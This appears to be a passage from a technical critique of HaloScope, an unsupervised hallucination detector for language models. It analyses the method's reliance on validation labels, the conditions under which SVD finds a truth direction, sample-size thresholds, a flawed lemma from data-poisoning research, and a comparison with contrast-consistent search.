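| Best single layer, weighted | 78.64 | 94.04 | 73.17 | 80.98 |
| Best single layer, unweighted | 77.24 | 90.26 | 71.72 | 80.18 |
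| Sum over all layers | 65.82 | 87.62 | 62.98 | 70.03 |

Summing across layers instead of picking one lowers HaloScope's score by 6 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA with Llama, that puts it behind the modified CCS. So a good part of HaloScope's advantage there comes from choosing the right layer, which Du and colleagues did using labels.

Weighting each direction by its singular value helped in all four cases, but not by much. The 1.4-point gain on TruthfulQA with Llama is well within the noise, while the 3.78-point gain on TyDiQA-GP is less likely to be noise because the standard error there is under 1 point.

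Performance also depended on the number of directions, k, and was best at a moderate value between 1 and 10. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that hallucinated answers occupy a small subspace, but the evidence is rather weak. The weights already concentrate the score on the first few directions, so raising k from 5 to 10 changes the ranking of the answers only a little, and the comparison used a single benchmark with 205 test answers.

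For OPT, reading only the layer's own update worked better than reading the hidden state after the whole layer. It raised the AUROC from 68.95 to 73.17 on TruthfulQA and from 75.72 to 80.98 on TyDiQA-GP. For Llama, the hidden state was read after the whole layer, which gave 78.64 on TruthfulQA, compared with 76.06 for the update alone.

HaloScope uses a different location for each model. The researchers seem to have compared the locations on the test questions rather than the validation questions, because the winning figures in the comparison are identical to the main results. Choosing a location this way can inflate the final score. The effect is probably small, since there were only three locations and, for each model, the same one won on both benchmarks. Still, with Llama's location, HaloScope's lead for OPT on TyDiQA-GP would have been 0.44 points instead of 5.7.

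### Does the subspace carry over to other questions?

If the leading directions reflect truthfulness in general, directions found on one benchmark should work on another. Du and colleagues tested this by computing the subspace from TriviaQA answers and using it to score TruthfulQA answers. The AUROC was 76.26, compared with 78.64 for a subspace computed from TruthfulQA itself. The difference is less than one standard error, and they call the transfer robust.

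In the transfer experiment, only the subspace came from TriviaQA. Du and colleagues used it to assign pseudo-labels to TruthfulQA answers, then trained a new classifier on those. The final detector was therefore trained on hundreds of TruthfulQA answers, though without their true labels. This is easier than applying a finished detector to a new kind of question, which many users would want to do. In their discussion of limitations, Du and colleagues write that the method still performs worse when the unlabeled answers differ drastically from the test answers.

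We also can't tell from this result what the shared directions represent. Both benchmarks use the same prompt, which asks for a concise answer to a short question. If the leading direction reflected the answer's length or how hesitant it sounded, it could transfer between the benchmarks just as well and would still help detect errors wherever long or hesitant answers are more often wrong.

### What the validation labels decide

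HaloScope uses the 100 labeled validation questions to choose the layer, k and the threshold T. Llama-2-7b has 32 layers, so ten values of k give 320 combinations of layer and k. The paper doesn't list the thresholds it tried, but if there were 17, as in the version of HaloScope that Li and colleagues built for their benchmark, there would be 5,440 possible detectors.

The threshold is the most interesting of the three because it sets the share of unlabeled answers that get the pseudo-label "hallucinated". The right share depends on the hallucination rate, which the method cannot measure directly. A hundred labels are enough to estimate it fairly well. If 30 of the validation answers are false, the standard error on the rate is 4.6 percentage points. The labels are also enough to detect when most answers are false, in which case the geometric argument for the score no longer holds.

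The 2024 paper defines the membership score so that distant answers always count as hallucinated, and it doesn't mention reversing the score when that assumption fails. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a more flexible procedure in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, which includes HaloScope as one of several detectors and shares a coauthor with it, HaloScope's first author. They write that they used the validation set to set the percentile for the pseudo-labels, the number of singular vectors and the "sign choice", and to decide which version of the trained classifier to keep.

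A sign choice uses labels to determine which end of the score means "hallucinated". It lets the method work when the truthful answers are the distant ones, but it brings back the need for labels, which squaring was meant to remove. Zhang and colleagues describe their own runs, so this doesn't prove that the 2024 experiments did the same. However, the benchmark version by Li and colleagues, who include two of HaloScope's three authors, also orients its score with labels, using the 60% of answers in its training split.

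Choosing a score's sign takes very few labels if the score is reasonably good. Suppose its true AUROC is 75 and the validation set has 50 answers of each kind. The standard error is then about 5 points, so the measured AUROC would have to be five standard errors too low to fall below 50 and give the wrong sign. With a weaker score, whose true AUROC is 55, the same validation set would give the wrong sign about one time in five.

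### How much can selection achieve with 100 answers?

Choosing the best of many settings on a small set of labels makes the chosen setting look better than it is, and one can estimate roughly how much better.

Take a score that has nothing to do with truth, so its real AUROC is 50. On m hallucinated and n truthful answers, the measured AUROC varies around 50 with variance

(m + n + 1) / (12mn),

here with AUROC as a fraction. For 50 answers of each kind, this is 101/30,000, and the standard error is 0.058, or 5.8 points. One useless score in six will therefore measure above 55.8 by luck alone.

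If a researcher tries 10 useless settings with independent errors and keeps the best, its expected validation AUROC is 58.9, which is 1.54 standard errors above the average. The expected best score rises to 62.0 with 32 settings, one for each layer, and to 66.8 with 320. A researcher who saw only that last score could easily believe that the method had found something.

The errors are in fact far from independent, because neighboring layers have similar hidden states and k = 5 gives nearly the same ranking as k = 6. If an unlucky set of validation questions lowers the AUROC at layer 14, it will lower it at layer 15 too. Each setting's error can be split into a part that all settings share and a part of its own. Only the second part affects which setting wins, so if every two settings have errors with correlation ρ, the winner's expected advantage is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

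| Useless settings tried | Expected best, independent | Expected best, ρ = 0.5 | Expected best, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 52.8 |
| 32 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 53.8 |
| 320 | 66.8 | 61.9 | 55.3 |

The correlations among HaloScope's real settings are surely higher between neighboring layers than between distant ones, so the true figure is probably between those in the last two columns. Allowing either sign adds to the effect. For a single useless score, picking the better sign gives an expected validation AUROC of 54.6.

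None of this inflates the numbers in the results table, because Du and colleagues measured those on separate test questions. A useless setting that scored 67 on the validation set by luck would be expected to score 50 on the test set, since the luck doesn't carry over. HaloScope's test scores in the 70s and above can't be a product of selection on the validation set. (The choice of where in the layer to read the hidden state is the exception, if Du and colleagues did make it on test questions.)

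The separate test set keeps selection from inflating the reported score, but the method still relies on labels, because the validation labels help find the layers that work better. Suppose one layer has a true AUROC of 78 and another 66. With 50 answers of each kind, choosing by validation score will pick the better layer about 95% of the time, even if the errors in the two scores are independent. Between layers at 78 and 76, it would pick the better one only about 62% of the time, but the wrong choice would lower AUROC by just 2 points. So 100 labels are poor at finding the very best setting, but they provide most of the benefit by ruling out bad ones.

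### Unsupervised or lightly supervised?

Du and colleagues present HaloScope as a method that learns from unlabeled data. According to their abstract, it needs no extra data collection or human annotations.

There is a decent case for that description. No label enters the singular value decomposition, the membership scores or the classifier's training loss. The validation labels are used only to choose one of 5,440 settings, so they contribute at most log₂ 5,440, or about 12.4 bits of information, to a classifier with about 4.2 million weights. Strictly speaking, no person annotated anything either, because BLEURT produced the labels from reference answers that came with the benchmarks.

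The description also follows a common convention of not counting validation labels as supervision. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues define a method as supervised if it needs correctness labels "during training or testing". They classify one version of their own method as unsupervised even though they tuned its layer and other settings on a validation split of 100 examples. Most machine learning papers tune on labeled validation data, so few methods would count as unsupervised if that alone made them supervised.

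The opposing argument is that someone who runs a chatbot and has only unlabeled conversations has no validation labels either. To follow the published procedure, they would have to find 100 questions with known answers or have someone check 100 answers, and they would probably have to do it again for a new model. This is a modest amount of work, but it is the kind of work the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

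*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* describes finding a principled method for choosing the layer as an open challenge. Without one, a user could use a rule of thumb, such as taking a layer slightly before the middle, which fits the Llama-2-7b results. The user could also add up the scores from all the layers, but this loses 6 to 13 points.

The 12.4 bits may also understate how much the labels help. The sign is only one bit, but getting it wrong turns an AUROC of 78 into 22. The labels' value depends on how much they improve the detector, and using them to choose the layer alone appears to improve it by more than HaloScope's lead over the best competing method on several of the benchmarks.

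Du and Li from the HaloScope paper were more open about using labels in a later paper they co-wrote, *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*. Its method trains a vector that separates the model's internal representations of truthful and hallucinated answers, starting with a small labeled set and adding unlabeled answers later. Zhang and colleagues call this method semi-supervised and mark it as needing supervision. Their convention therefore counts a method as supervised if it trains on a few labels, but not if it uses 100 labels for validation, even though a user would have to get both sets of labels in the same way.

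"Lightly supervised" seems a fairer name than "unsupervised" for the procedure that produced the 2024 results. The training step is unsupervised, and the whole method would be too if someone fixed the layer, k, threshold and sign in advance and then reported results on a new model.

The paper also lacks the comparison that would best show what the unlabeled answers contribute. On TruthfulQA, HaloScope had 100 labeled validation answers and 512 unlabeled ones, while the supervised classifier had labels for all 512. The missing comparison is a supervised probe trained on only the 100 labeled answers. If it had scored around 65, most of HaloScope's performance would be due to the unlabeled answers, whereas a score around 77 would mean they added little.

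## When is the leading singular direction a truth direction?

Truthful and hallucinated answers don't necessarily differ along the leading singular direction. In a simple model where each group of answers has an average and a spread, we can work out exactly when they do, and when the squared score then ranks the answers correctly.

### How the variance splits

Let Δ = m_hal − m_true be the vector from the average truthful embedding to the average hallucinated one. Suppose for now that both groups have the same within-class covariance matrix Σ_W. Then, for a unit vector v, vᵀΣ_W v is the variance of each group's embeddings along v.

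As before, centering puts the truthful group's average at −πΔ and the hallucinated group's at (1 − π)Δ. Weighted by the sizes of the groups, their squared distances from the center average

(1 − π)π²‖Δ‖² + π(1 − π)²‖Δ‖² = π(1 − π)‖Δ‖².

The same calculation with matrices gives the total covariance:

Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ.

The leading direction v₁ is the unit vector that maximizes

vᵀΣv = vᵀΣ_W v + π(1 − π)⟨v, Δ⟩².

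Only the between-class variance, the term containing Δ, comes from the difference between the groups' averages. Anything else that makes answers differ, such as topic, length or format, contributes to Σ_W.

If the scatter were the same in every direction, vᵀΣ_W v would be a constant, and v₁ would point along Δ however small the gap was (given unlimited data). Hidden states aren't like that. The next simplest case is that Δ is an eigenvector of Σ_W, meaning that the scatter along Δ is uncorrelated with the scatter in perpendicular directions. Then Δ is also an eigenvector of Σ, and it leads only if

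(within-class variance along Δ) + π(1 − π)‖Δ‖²

is larger than the variance along every perpendicular direction.

Suppose the gap is ‖Δ‖ = 4, the within-class variance along Δ is 1, and the variance along one perpendicular direction, which reflects the question's topic, is 6.

| Hallucination rate π | Between-class variance | Total variance along Δ | Variance along topic | Leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
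| 0.2 | 2.56 | 3.56 | 6 | topic |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | topic |
| 0.8 | 2.56 | 3.56 | 6 | topic |

The topic direction ranks first in every case, even though the true and false groups are four standard deviations apart. If both groups are normally distributed, a supervised probe that used Δ would have an AUROC of 0.998. For the truth direction to rank first, the gap would have to grow to about 4.5 standard deviations at π = 0.5, or 5.6 at π = 0.2 or 0.8. SVD can therefore rank the truth direction second or much lower even when a model's hidden states separate true from false almost perfectly along it.

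Using several singular directions helps if Δ ranks high among them. In the example with π = 0.2, a membership score with k = 2 includes both the topic direction and Δ, and its AUROC is just under 0.8, compared with 0.95 for the squared position along Δ alone. The topic direction adds noise to the score, and the singular-value weights amplify that noise.

### When the gap is not an eigenvector

In real data, Δ has no reason to line up with an eigenvector of Σ_W. If false answers are somewhat more common on some topics than on others, for instance, Δ has a component along the topic direction. The leading direction is then a compromise. Solving Σv₁ = λ₁v₁ for v₁ gives

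v₁ ∝ (λ₁I − Σ_W)⁻¹Δ,

where λ₁ is the total variance along v₁. Written in the eigenvectors of Σ_W, with within-class variance sⱼ² and gap Δⱼ along the j-th of them, the j-th entry of v₁ is proportional to

Δⱼ / (λ₁ − sⱼ²).

Fisher's discriminant, the best linear direction for telling the groups apart, has entries proportional to Δⱼ / sⱼ², so it gives less weight to directions in which answers of the same kind vary a lot. The leading singular direction gives those directions more weight, and much more when sⱼ² is close to λ₁.

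Suppose the within-class variance is 1 along one axis and 6 along the topic axis, π is 0.2, and Δ is (4, 1), so the gap leans only 14 degrees toward the topic. The total covariance matrix is

Σ = [3.56, 0.64; 0.64, 6.16],

and its leading direction is about (0.23, 0.97). That is 63 degrees away from Δ. The group averages are 1.9 apart along v₁, but answers in the same group have a standard deviation of 2.4. A signed projection would have an AUROC of 0.71 and a squared one 0.55, compared with 0.998 for Fisher's discriminant. A leading direction that is mostly topic can thus detect errors a little better than chance, simply because the model makes more errors on some topics.

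Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, proved that for a mixture of two normal distributions, the principal components with the largest eigenvalues don't necessarily contain more of the distance between the groups. In one of Chang's generated data sets, that distance lies in the components with the largest and the smallest eigenvalues, so someone who kept only the top few would lose the part in the smallest.

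Brubaker and Vempala (2008), in *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering*, describe the worst case as two parallel pancakes, wide, flat groups stacked a short distance apart. A plane between them separates them perfectly, but the leading directions lie within the pancakes because the points vary most there. They first rescale the data so that every direction has the same variance. Plain SVD then has no reason to prefer one direction over another, so they give points near the center more weight and look at how the average or the covariance changes. For two normally distributed groups, the method needs the gap to be large only relative to the scatter in the direction that separates them.

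This remedy would be hard to use on HaloScope's data. Rescaling every direction requires inverting the covariance matrix, and 512 answers are too few for that in 4,096 dimensions.

### Why finding the direction is not enough

Now suppose that nothing competes with Δ and SVD finds it exactly. The two groups' expected squared positions along it are

truthful: π²‖Δ‖² + s_true²

hallucinated: (1 − π)²‖Δ‖² + s_hal²,

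where s_true² and s_hal² are the two groups' variances along Δ. The difference is

(1 − 2π)‖Δ‖² + (s_hal² − s_true²).

With equal variances, this is positive only when π is below 0.5, in line with the earlier arithmetic on distances.

One can also calculate the AUROC. A hallucinated answer at position X outscores a truthful one at position Y if X² > Y², which happens exactly when X − Y and X + Y have the same sign. If both groups are normal with the same variance, these two quantities are independent, so the AUROC is

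pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), with p = Φ(δ/√2) and q = Φ((1 − 2π)δ/√2).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, δ is the gap measured in within-class standard deviations, and p is the AUROC of the signed projection. When π = 0.5, q is also 0.5, and the formula gives exactly 0.5 for any p.

| π | Truthful center | Hallucinated center | Mean squared position, truthful | Mean squared position, hallucinated | AUROC, signed | AUROC, squared |
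|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.8 | 3.2 | 1.64 | 11.24 | 0.998 | 0.953 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.998 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | −3.2 | 0.8 | 11.24 | 1.64 | 0.998 | 0.047 |

The between-class variance π(1 − π)‖Δ‖² is greatest at π = 0.5, so the direction is easiest to find at the same hallucination rate that makes the squared score useless. At that rate, a threshold of 2 on the distance from the center would flag half of the truthful answers and half of the hallucinated ones, and a classifier trained on those pseudo-labels would learn to distinguish answers by their distance from the center. The squared score's AUROC has already fallen to 0.87 at π = 0.3 and 0.71 at π = 0.4.

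When π is above 0.5, the score is informative but reversed. The benchmark version of HaloScope by Li and colleagues would not show this, because it uses labels to choose the score's orientation. At π = 0.5, neither orientation helps.

Unequal variances change the picture. Suppose the groups have the same average but the hallucinated answers scatter r times as widely along v₁. The AUROC of the squared score is then

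(2/π̂) arctan(r), where π̂ is the number 3.14159… and not the hallucination rate.

This gives 0.70 for r = 2 and 0.80 for r = 3, at every hallucination rate. SVD also finds the direction more easily as hallucinations become more common, because they add variance along it. A signed projection would perform at chance. When the two groups' means differ and most answers are false, extra variance can still give hallucinated answers the higher average score, but the amount needed is large. With ‖Δ‖ = 4 and π = 0.8, their variance would have to exceed that of the truthful answers by at least 9.6.

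### Which case applies to HaloScope?

Du and colleagues don't report the hallucination rate, π, for any of their benchmarks. They write only that it can be "a moderately small value" in practice. That is a reasonable description of a current chatbot answering everyday questions, but it is less obviously true of a 7-billion-parameter model answering TruthfulQA, whose questions are written to elicit mistakes. The labeling rule raises π further, because it counts a correct answer as a hallucination if the wording differs too much from the reference.

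OPT-6.7b on TriviaQA is the most doubtful case. A small model without chat training probably gets most trivia questions wrong when it has no text to consult, yet HaloScope had an AUROC of 72.36 there. If π was above 0.5, either the false answers scattered more widely than the true ones or someone used the validation labels to reverse the score. Reporting π alongside each AUROC would require no extra labeling, since the test labels already exist.

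The supervised results give a rough estimate of the gap between the class means. On TruthfulQA with Llama-2-7b, the classifier trained on labels had an AUROC of 81.04%. If this came from a single direction along which both classes were normally distributed with equal variance, their means would be 1.24 standard deviations apart. The between-class variance along that direction would then be at most 0.39 times the within-class variance, so any other direction with a total variance of 1.4 times that within-class variance would rank above it.

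The same gap limits the squared score. When hallucinations are very rare, its AUROC approaches p² + (1 − p)², or 0.69, and at π = 0.2 it is 0.62. HaloScope's AUROC was higher, at 0.7864. The underlying gap may be bigger than the supervised result suggests, since that classifier had only 512 labels. If not, either the equal-variance model is wrong for this data or the second stage is correcting the first stage's errors.

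The classifier could make such a repair. If π is below 0.5, most of the flagged answers lie on the hallucinated side, and a classifier with little training may settle on a nearly linear rule that points to that side. It would then work like a signed projection, which would fit the finding that it did better than projecting new answers onto the subspace. The repair would fail at π = 0.5, where neither side has more flagged answers. The published tests can't distinguish this explanation from wider scatter among the false answers, although plotting the scores by group for each benchmark would help. Du and colleagues give one such plot, for TyDiQA-GP, the benchmark on which the method did best, and it shows the two groups separating reasonably well.

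### How many answers does it take?

So far we have assumed that we know the exact covariance matrix. In practice we estimate it from N answers, and random scatter can make an ordinary direction look important.

The standard tool for this is the spiked covariance model, in which the data are random noise with equal variance in every direction, plus a few directions ("spikes") with extra variance. In this model, *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) describes a sharp threshold named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. If the number of dimensions d and the number of samples N grow together with d/N approaching c, a spike shows up in the sample's eigenvalues only if its extra variance exceeds

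(noise variance) × √c.

For Llama-2-7b on TruthfulQA, c = 4,096/512 = 8, and with unit noise the threshold is √8, or about 2.83.

This happens because a sample of noise in thousands of dimensions always varies more in some directions than in others by chance. With c = 8, the largest variance in a sample of pure noise is close to (1 + √8)², or 14.7, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. According to *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009), PCA fails roughly when the noise in the sample covariance matrix becomes as large as the signal.

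In the running example without the topic direction, the between-class variance is 2.56 at π = 0.2 or 0.8, below the threshold. According to *Sparse PCA* (2024), the leading direction of the sample is then asymptotically orthogonal to the true one. No other method can do better in this Gaussian model if the true direction is equally likely to be any direction. So SVD on 512 unlabeled answers would miss a gap that would give a probe an AUROC of 0.998, although with labels one would at least know which answers to average.

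At π = 0.5 the between-class variance is 4, and SVD finds the direction, but only just. Its variance in the sample is about 15.0, compared with 14.7 for the noise. A formula that *A General Framework For Consistency of Principal Component Analysis* (2012) attributes to Paul gives the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions. For a spike with extra variance θ and unit noise it is

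(θ² − c) / (θ² + cθ),

or zero if θ² is below c. (Paul proved it for c below 1, but it holds above 1 too.) With θ = 4 and c = 8 it is 8/48, or one sixth, which means an angle of 66 degrees. The groups are 1.6 standard deviations apart along the estimated direction instead of 4, and the AUROC of a signed projection falls from 0.998 to 0.88.

Recovery improves slowly with more answers. At π = 0.2, the direction becomes detectable at 625 answers, and the squared cosine reaches one half at about 2,850.

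### Why real hidden states need a different count

These thresholds assume equal noise in all 4,096 dimensions. Real hidden states vary a lot in some directions and very little in most others. The low-variance directions add almost no noise, so counting them equally makes the problem look harder than it is.

Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Asymptotics and Concentration Bounds for Bilinear Forms of Spectral Projectors*, use the effective rank instead:

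r(Σ) = (sum of the variances in all directions) / (largest variance).

The effective rank r(Σ) equals d when all the variances are equal. If the variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on over 4,096 directions, it is 8.9. According to *Asymptotically Efficient Estimation of Smooth Functionals of Covariance Operators* (2017), the error of the sample covariance matrix for Gaussian data, relative to the largest variance, depends on r(Σ)/N rather than directly on d. *Normal approximation and concentration of spectral projectors of sample covariance* (2015) shows that the estimated principal directions also converge to the true ones if the effective rank is small compared with N. The leading variance must be well above the next one, because SVD can't separate two directions with nearly equal variances.

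HaloScope's results suggest a low effective rank. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was about as good with 100 unlabeled answers as with 500. If noise were equal in every dimension, the threshold would have been 6.4 with 100 answers and 2.9 with 500, so we would expect a large difference in AUROC.

A low effective rank guarantees a good estimate of the leading direction, but that direction may represent topic rather than truthfulness. For a weaker direction, the guarantee can be too loose to be useful, because the error is relative to the largest variance. If the largest variance is 100, the effective rank is 20 and N is 512, the error can be around 100 × √(20/512), or 20, ignoring constants. An error that large could hide a truth direction with a total variance of 5. The uneven variances that make the leading direction easy to estimate also make it less likely to be the truth direction.

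### Checking the separation lemma for poisoned data

The work on poisoned training data behind the squared score includes proofs. Tran and colleagues consider a mixture of clean examples and a share ε of poisoned ones, with ε below one half. They assume that neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction. Their lemma states that if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

there is a threshold on the distance from the overall average, measured along the leading direction, such that less than a share ε of the clean examples lie beyond it and less than a share ε of the poisoned ones lie within it.

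The bound σ² covers every direction, so a large variance along the topic direction counts even if it is unrelated to truth. This is how the lemma guarantees that Δ dominates the leading direction. In the running example with π = 0.2, the topic variance of 6 would require a gap of at least 13.4, but the actual gap is 4.

The lemma is also false for some values of ε. One counterexample has ε = 0.4 and σ² = 1, which makes the required gap between the group averages √15, or about 3.87. All the data lie on a line, and each group has two equally common values, one unit above and one unit below its average. Half of the clean examples are then 2.55 from the overall average and half are 0.55 from it, while half of the poisoned examples are 1.32 from it and half are 3.32. The threshold must be at least 2.55 to keep the share of clean examples beyond it under 40%, but at most 1.32 to keep the share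 of poisoned examples within it under 40%, so no threshold meets both conditions.

The slip in the proof is the same issue that affects HaloScope at high hallucination rates. If the group averages are a distance g apart along the leading direction, the clean one is εg from the overall average and the poisoned one (1 − ε)g. The score can only use the difference, (1 − 2ε)g, but the proof uses all of g. Putting the factor back and following the rest of the argument gives the condition

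‖Δ‖² ≥ (σ²/ε) × [1/(1 − ε) + 4/(1 − 2ε)²].

| Share ε | Gap required by the lemma (in units of σ) | Gap required after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| 0.2 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| 0.4 | 3.9 | 15.9 |

As stated, the lemma implies that the task gets easier as the two groups approach equal size. With the correction, the task gets harder once ε exceeds about 0.2, and the required gap grows without limit as ε approaches 0.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a smaller gap can be enough when the groups are normally distributed. The error would matter for a language model that gets 40% of its answers wrong, but it hardly matters for Tran and colleagues, who poisoned 5% or 10% of the images with a given label and describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary.

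Their setting is also easier because they run SVD separately on the images with each label, so the clean examples are all birds, or all cats. When they merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets to increase the variance, the method still removed every poisoned image from that class in all eight runs. But HaloScope's "clean" group is far more varied than that, since it pools answers to hundreds of unrelated questions.

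They could also check that the poisoned images caused the leading singular direction. For images labeled as cats, the largest singular value was 1,017 without the poisoned images and 1,884 with them, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. Anyone with a labeled benchmark could run the same comparison on hallucinations by computing the singular values with and without the false answers.

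The finite-sample version of the lemma requires N to be on the order of d log N/ε, but HaloScope's 512 answers are fewer than d alone.

### Checking the guarantee for SAL

HaloScope's predecessor SAL comes with theorems of its own. Its authors, Du and colleagues, bound the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in terms of the following quantities:

- R*, the lowest average loss that any classifier of the chosen type can reach on familiar data
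- β, a bound on how quickly the gradient of the loss can change
- ζ, a lower bound on the distance between the average gradients of the familiar data and of the unlabeled mixture

With enough data, the familiar examples in the mixture have an average score of at most about 8βR*. The average score of the unfamiliar ones is at least about

(0.98η²ζ² − 8βR*) / π,

where η is a number between 0 and 1. If the classifier can fit the familiar data almost perfectly, R* is close to zero, and so are the familiar examples' scores.

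This is the kind of result HaloScope would need, and its main condition resembles the one in the poisoning lemma. The mixture differs from the familiar data only through its unfamiliar share, so if the average gradients of the two kinds of input are D apart, ζ is less than πD. A further theorem promises that SAL misses no unfamiliar examples, apart from errors that shrink with more data, if

ζ ≥ 2.011√(8βR*) + 1.011√π.

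When R* is zero, this requires D² to be larger than about 1/π, just as the lemma requires ‖Δ‖² to be larger than a multiple of 1/ε.

That guarantee does not hold, however. Doubling the loss function doubles every gradient, and if the threshold is scaled to match, SAL flags the same examples. But ζ and √(8βR*) both double while √π stays the same, so one could often satisfy the condition by rescaling the loss. The error is in the proof, which divides each score by the largest possible score to bring it between 0 and 1, but then uses a lower bound for the average of the undivided scores. If the bound is divided too, the proof rules out missed examples only when the average score of the unfamiliar examples equals the highest possible score.

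The experiments fit the weaker reading. When the unfamiliar inputs were texture photographs, SAL's filter missed 17% of them with CIFAR-10 (small images in ten categories) as the familiar data, and 30% with CIFAR-100 (a hundred categories). It wrongly flagged 1.8% and 3.7% of the familiar images, respectively. The result about average scores doesn't depend on the faulty step.

### What HaloScope lacks

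Neither proof applies to HaloScope, and Du and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Du's dissertation includes a theoretical analysis section in its chapter on SAL but not in its chapter on HaloScope.

The most serious omission is that nothing in HaloScope pulls the embeddings of truthful answers together. In SAL, training the classifier pushes the gradients of familiar examples toward zero, whatever the pictures show, so these examples add little variation that could mask the unfamiliar inputs. A language model's training doesn't push a true answer about volcanoes and a true answer about kings toward the same embedding. HaloScope therefore has no counterpart to a small R*, and differences in topic can contribute any amount of variance.

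HaloScope also cannot measure from the average truthful answer, because its generations are unlabeled. In the running example, doing so would change the contribution of Δ from π(1 − π)‖Δ‖² to π‖Δ‖², which is 3.2, 8 and 12.8 for the three hallucination rates. With the within-class variance of 1 added, the total along Δ would exceed the topic direction's 6 at π = 0.5 and 0.8. The squared score along Δ would have an AUROC of 0.995 at every rate.

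A set of answers known to be true could supply part of this. One could find v₁ with ordinary centering, then use the known answers only to decide where zero lies along it. With, say, 100 such answers and unit noise in each dimension, the error along v₁ would be about 0.1. This would prevent the reversal at high hallucination rates, but it would require checking the 100 answers and wouldn't help if v₁ was the topic direction. Centering the whole embedding matrix on the average of the known answers would be a mistake, because in 4,096 dimensions that average would be off by about √(4,096/100), or 6.4. The error would shift every answer the same way and create a false leading direction.

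## How does contrast-consistent search differ, and which works better?

HaloScope has one answer per question, so it can only compare an answer with answers to other questions. Differences in topic make that comparison harder. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) compares each statement with its negation. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed CCS for yes-no questions, aiming to recover what a model internally represents as true even when its output is false.

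### How CCS works

CCS turns each question into two statements, called a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes" and x⁻ is the question followed by "No". One statement is true, but CCS has no label showing which. The model processes both without generating anything, and the hidden state of each statement's last token becomes its embedding.

The two embeddings differ because they end in different words and because only one of the statements is true. To remove the effect of the word, CCS normalizes the two sets separately. It subtracts the average yes embedding from every yes embedding, and the average no embedding from every no embedding. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the numbers, but the method works without this.)

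In this invented example, the first number depends mostly on the topic, and the second depends on the final word and on whether the statement is true.

| Question | Yes version | No version | Yes, normalized | No, normalized | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | (2, 6) | (1, 1) | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) | (0, 2) |
| Are sharks mammals? | (2, 4) | (1, 3) | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) | (0, −2) |
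| Is gold a metal? | (8, 6) | (7, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (0, 2) |
| Is helium a metal? | (8, 4) | (7, 3) | (3, −1) | (3, 1) | (0, −2) |

The average embedding is (5, 5) for yes and (4, 2) for no. Before normalization, the yes version of every question has the higher second number, whether or not "yes" is right. After normalization, the second number is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one.

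This works only if each answer is right reasonably often. If "yes" were always right, every yes embedding would contain the same truth component, and subtracting the average would remove it. Burns and colleagues balanced their data so that each answer was right half the time, which requires labels.

CCS then fits a linear probe,

p(x) = σ(θᵀφ̃(x) + b),

where φ̃(x) is the normalized embedding, θ is a list of weights and b is a constant. The loss for one pair is

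[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²,

and training minimizes its average over all pairs. The squared bracket is the consistency term. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. On its own, it would allow a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. The other part, the confidence term, prevents this because it is zero only when at least one of the two probabilities is 0. By itself, the confidence term would allow a probe that outputs 0 for everything, which the consistency term rules out.

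Suppose a probe gives the yes version of the cat question a probability of 0.9 and the no version 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. The next table compares several choices of θ, using the cat embeddings from the example with b = 0.

| θ | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
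| (0, 3) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| (0, −3) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.002 | 0.82 |
| (1, 1) | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.0003 | 0.74 |

With θ = (1, 0), the probe responds only to the topic. It gives both versions the same low probability, so the consistency term is large. The lowest loss a probe can reach while ignoring its input is 0.2, by always outputting 0.4.

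To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and the answer is "yes" if the average is above 0.5. But θ = (0, 3) and θ = (0, −3) have the same loss and give opposite answers, so the loss can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used the test labels to find which of the two did better and reported that result. They also suggest a way to settle the sign without labels, by joining pairs of statements with "and". If half of the statements are true, only about a quarter of randomly joined pairs will be, so the more common answer for the pairs should be the one that means "false".

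Their experiments covered six models and ten data sets, including movie reviews, news topics and reading comprehension, with every task recast as a choice between two answers. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward one label. A supervised probe averaged 83.7%. (These averages leave out one model, T0, whose training data overlapped with the tests.)

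### The leading direction of the differences

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler version without the probe. They subtracted each normalized "no" embedding from its "yes" partner, took the top principal component of the differences, and split the questions by which side of zero they fell on. This averaged 70.1%, about one point below CCS.

It is the closest relative of HaloScope's first step. HaloScope finds the direction along which answers vary most, and this variant finds

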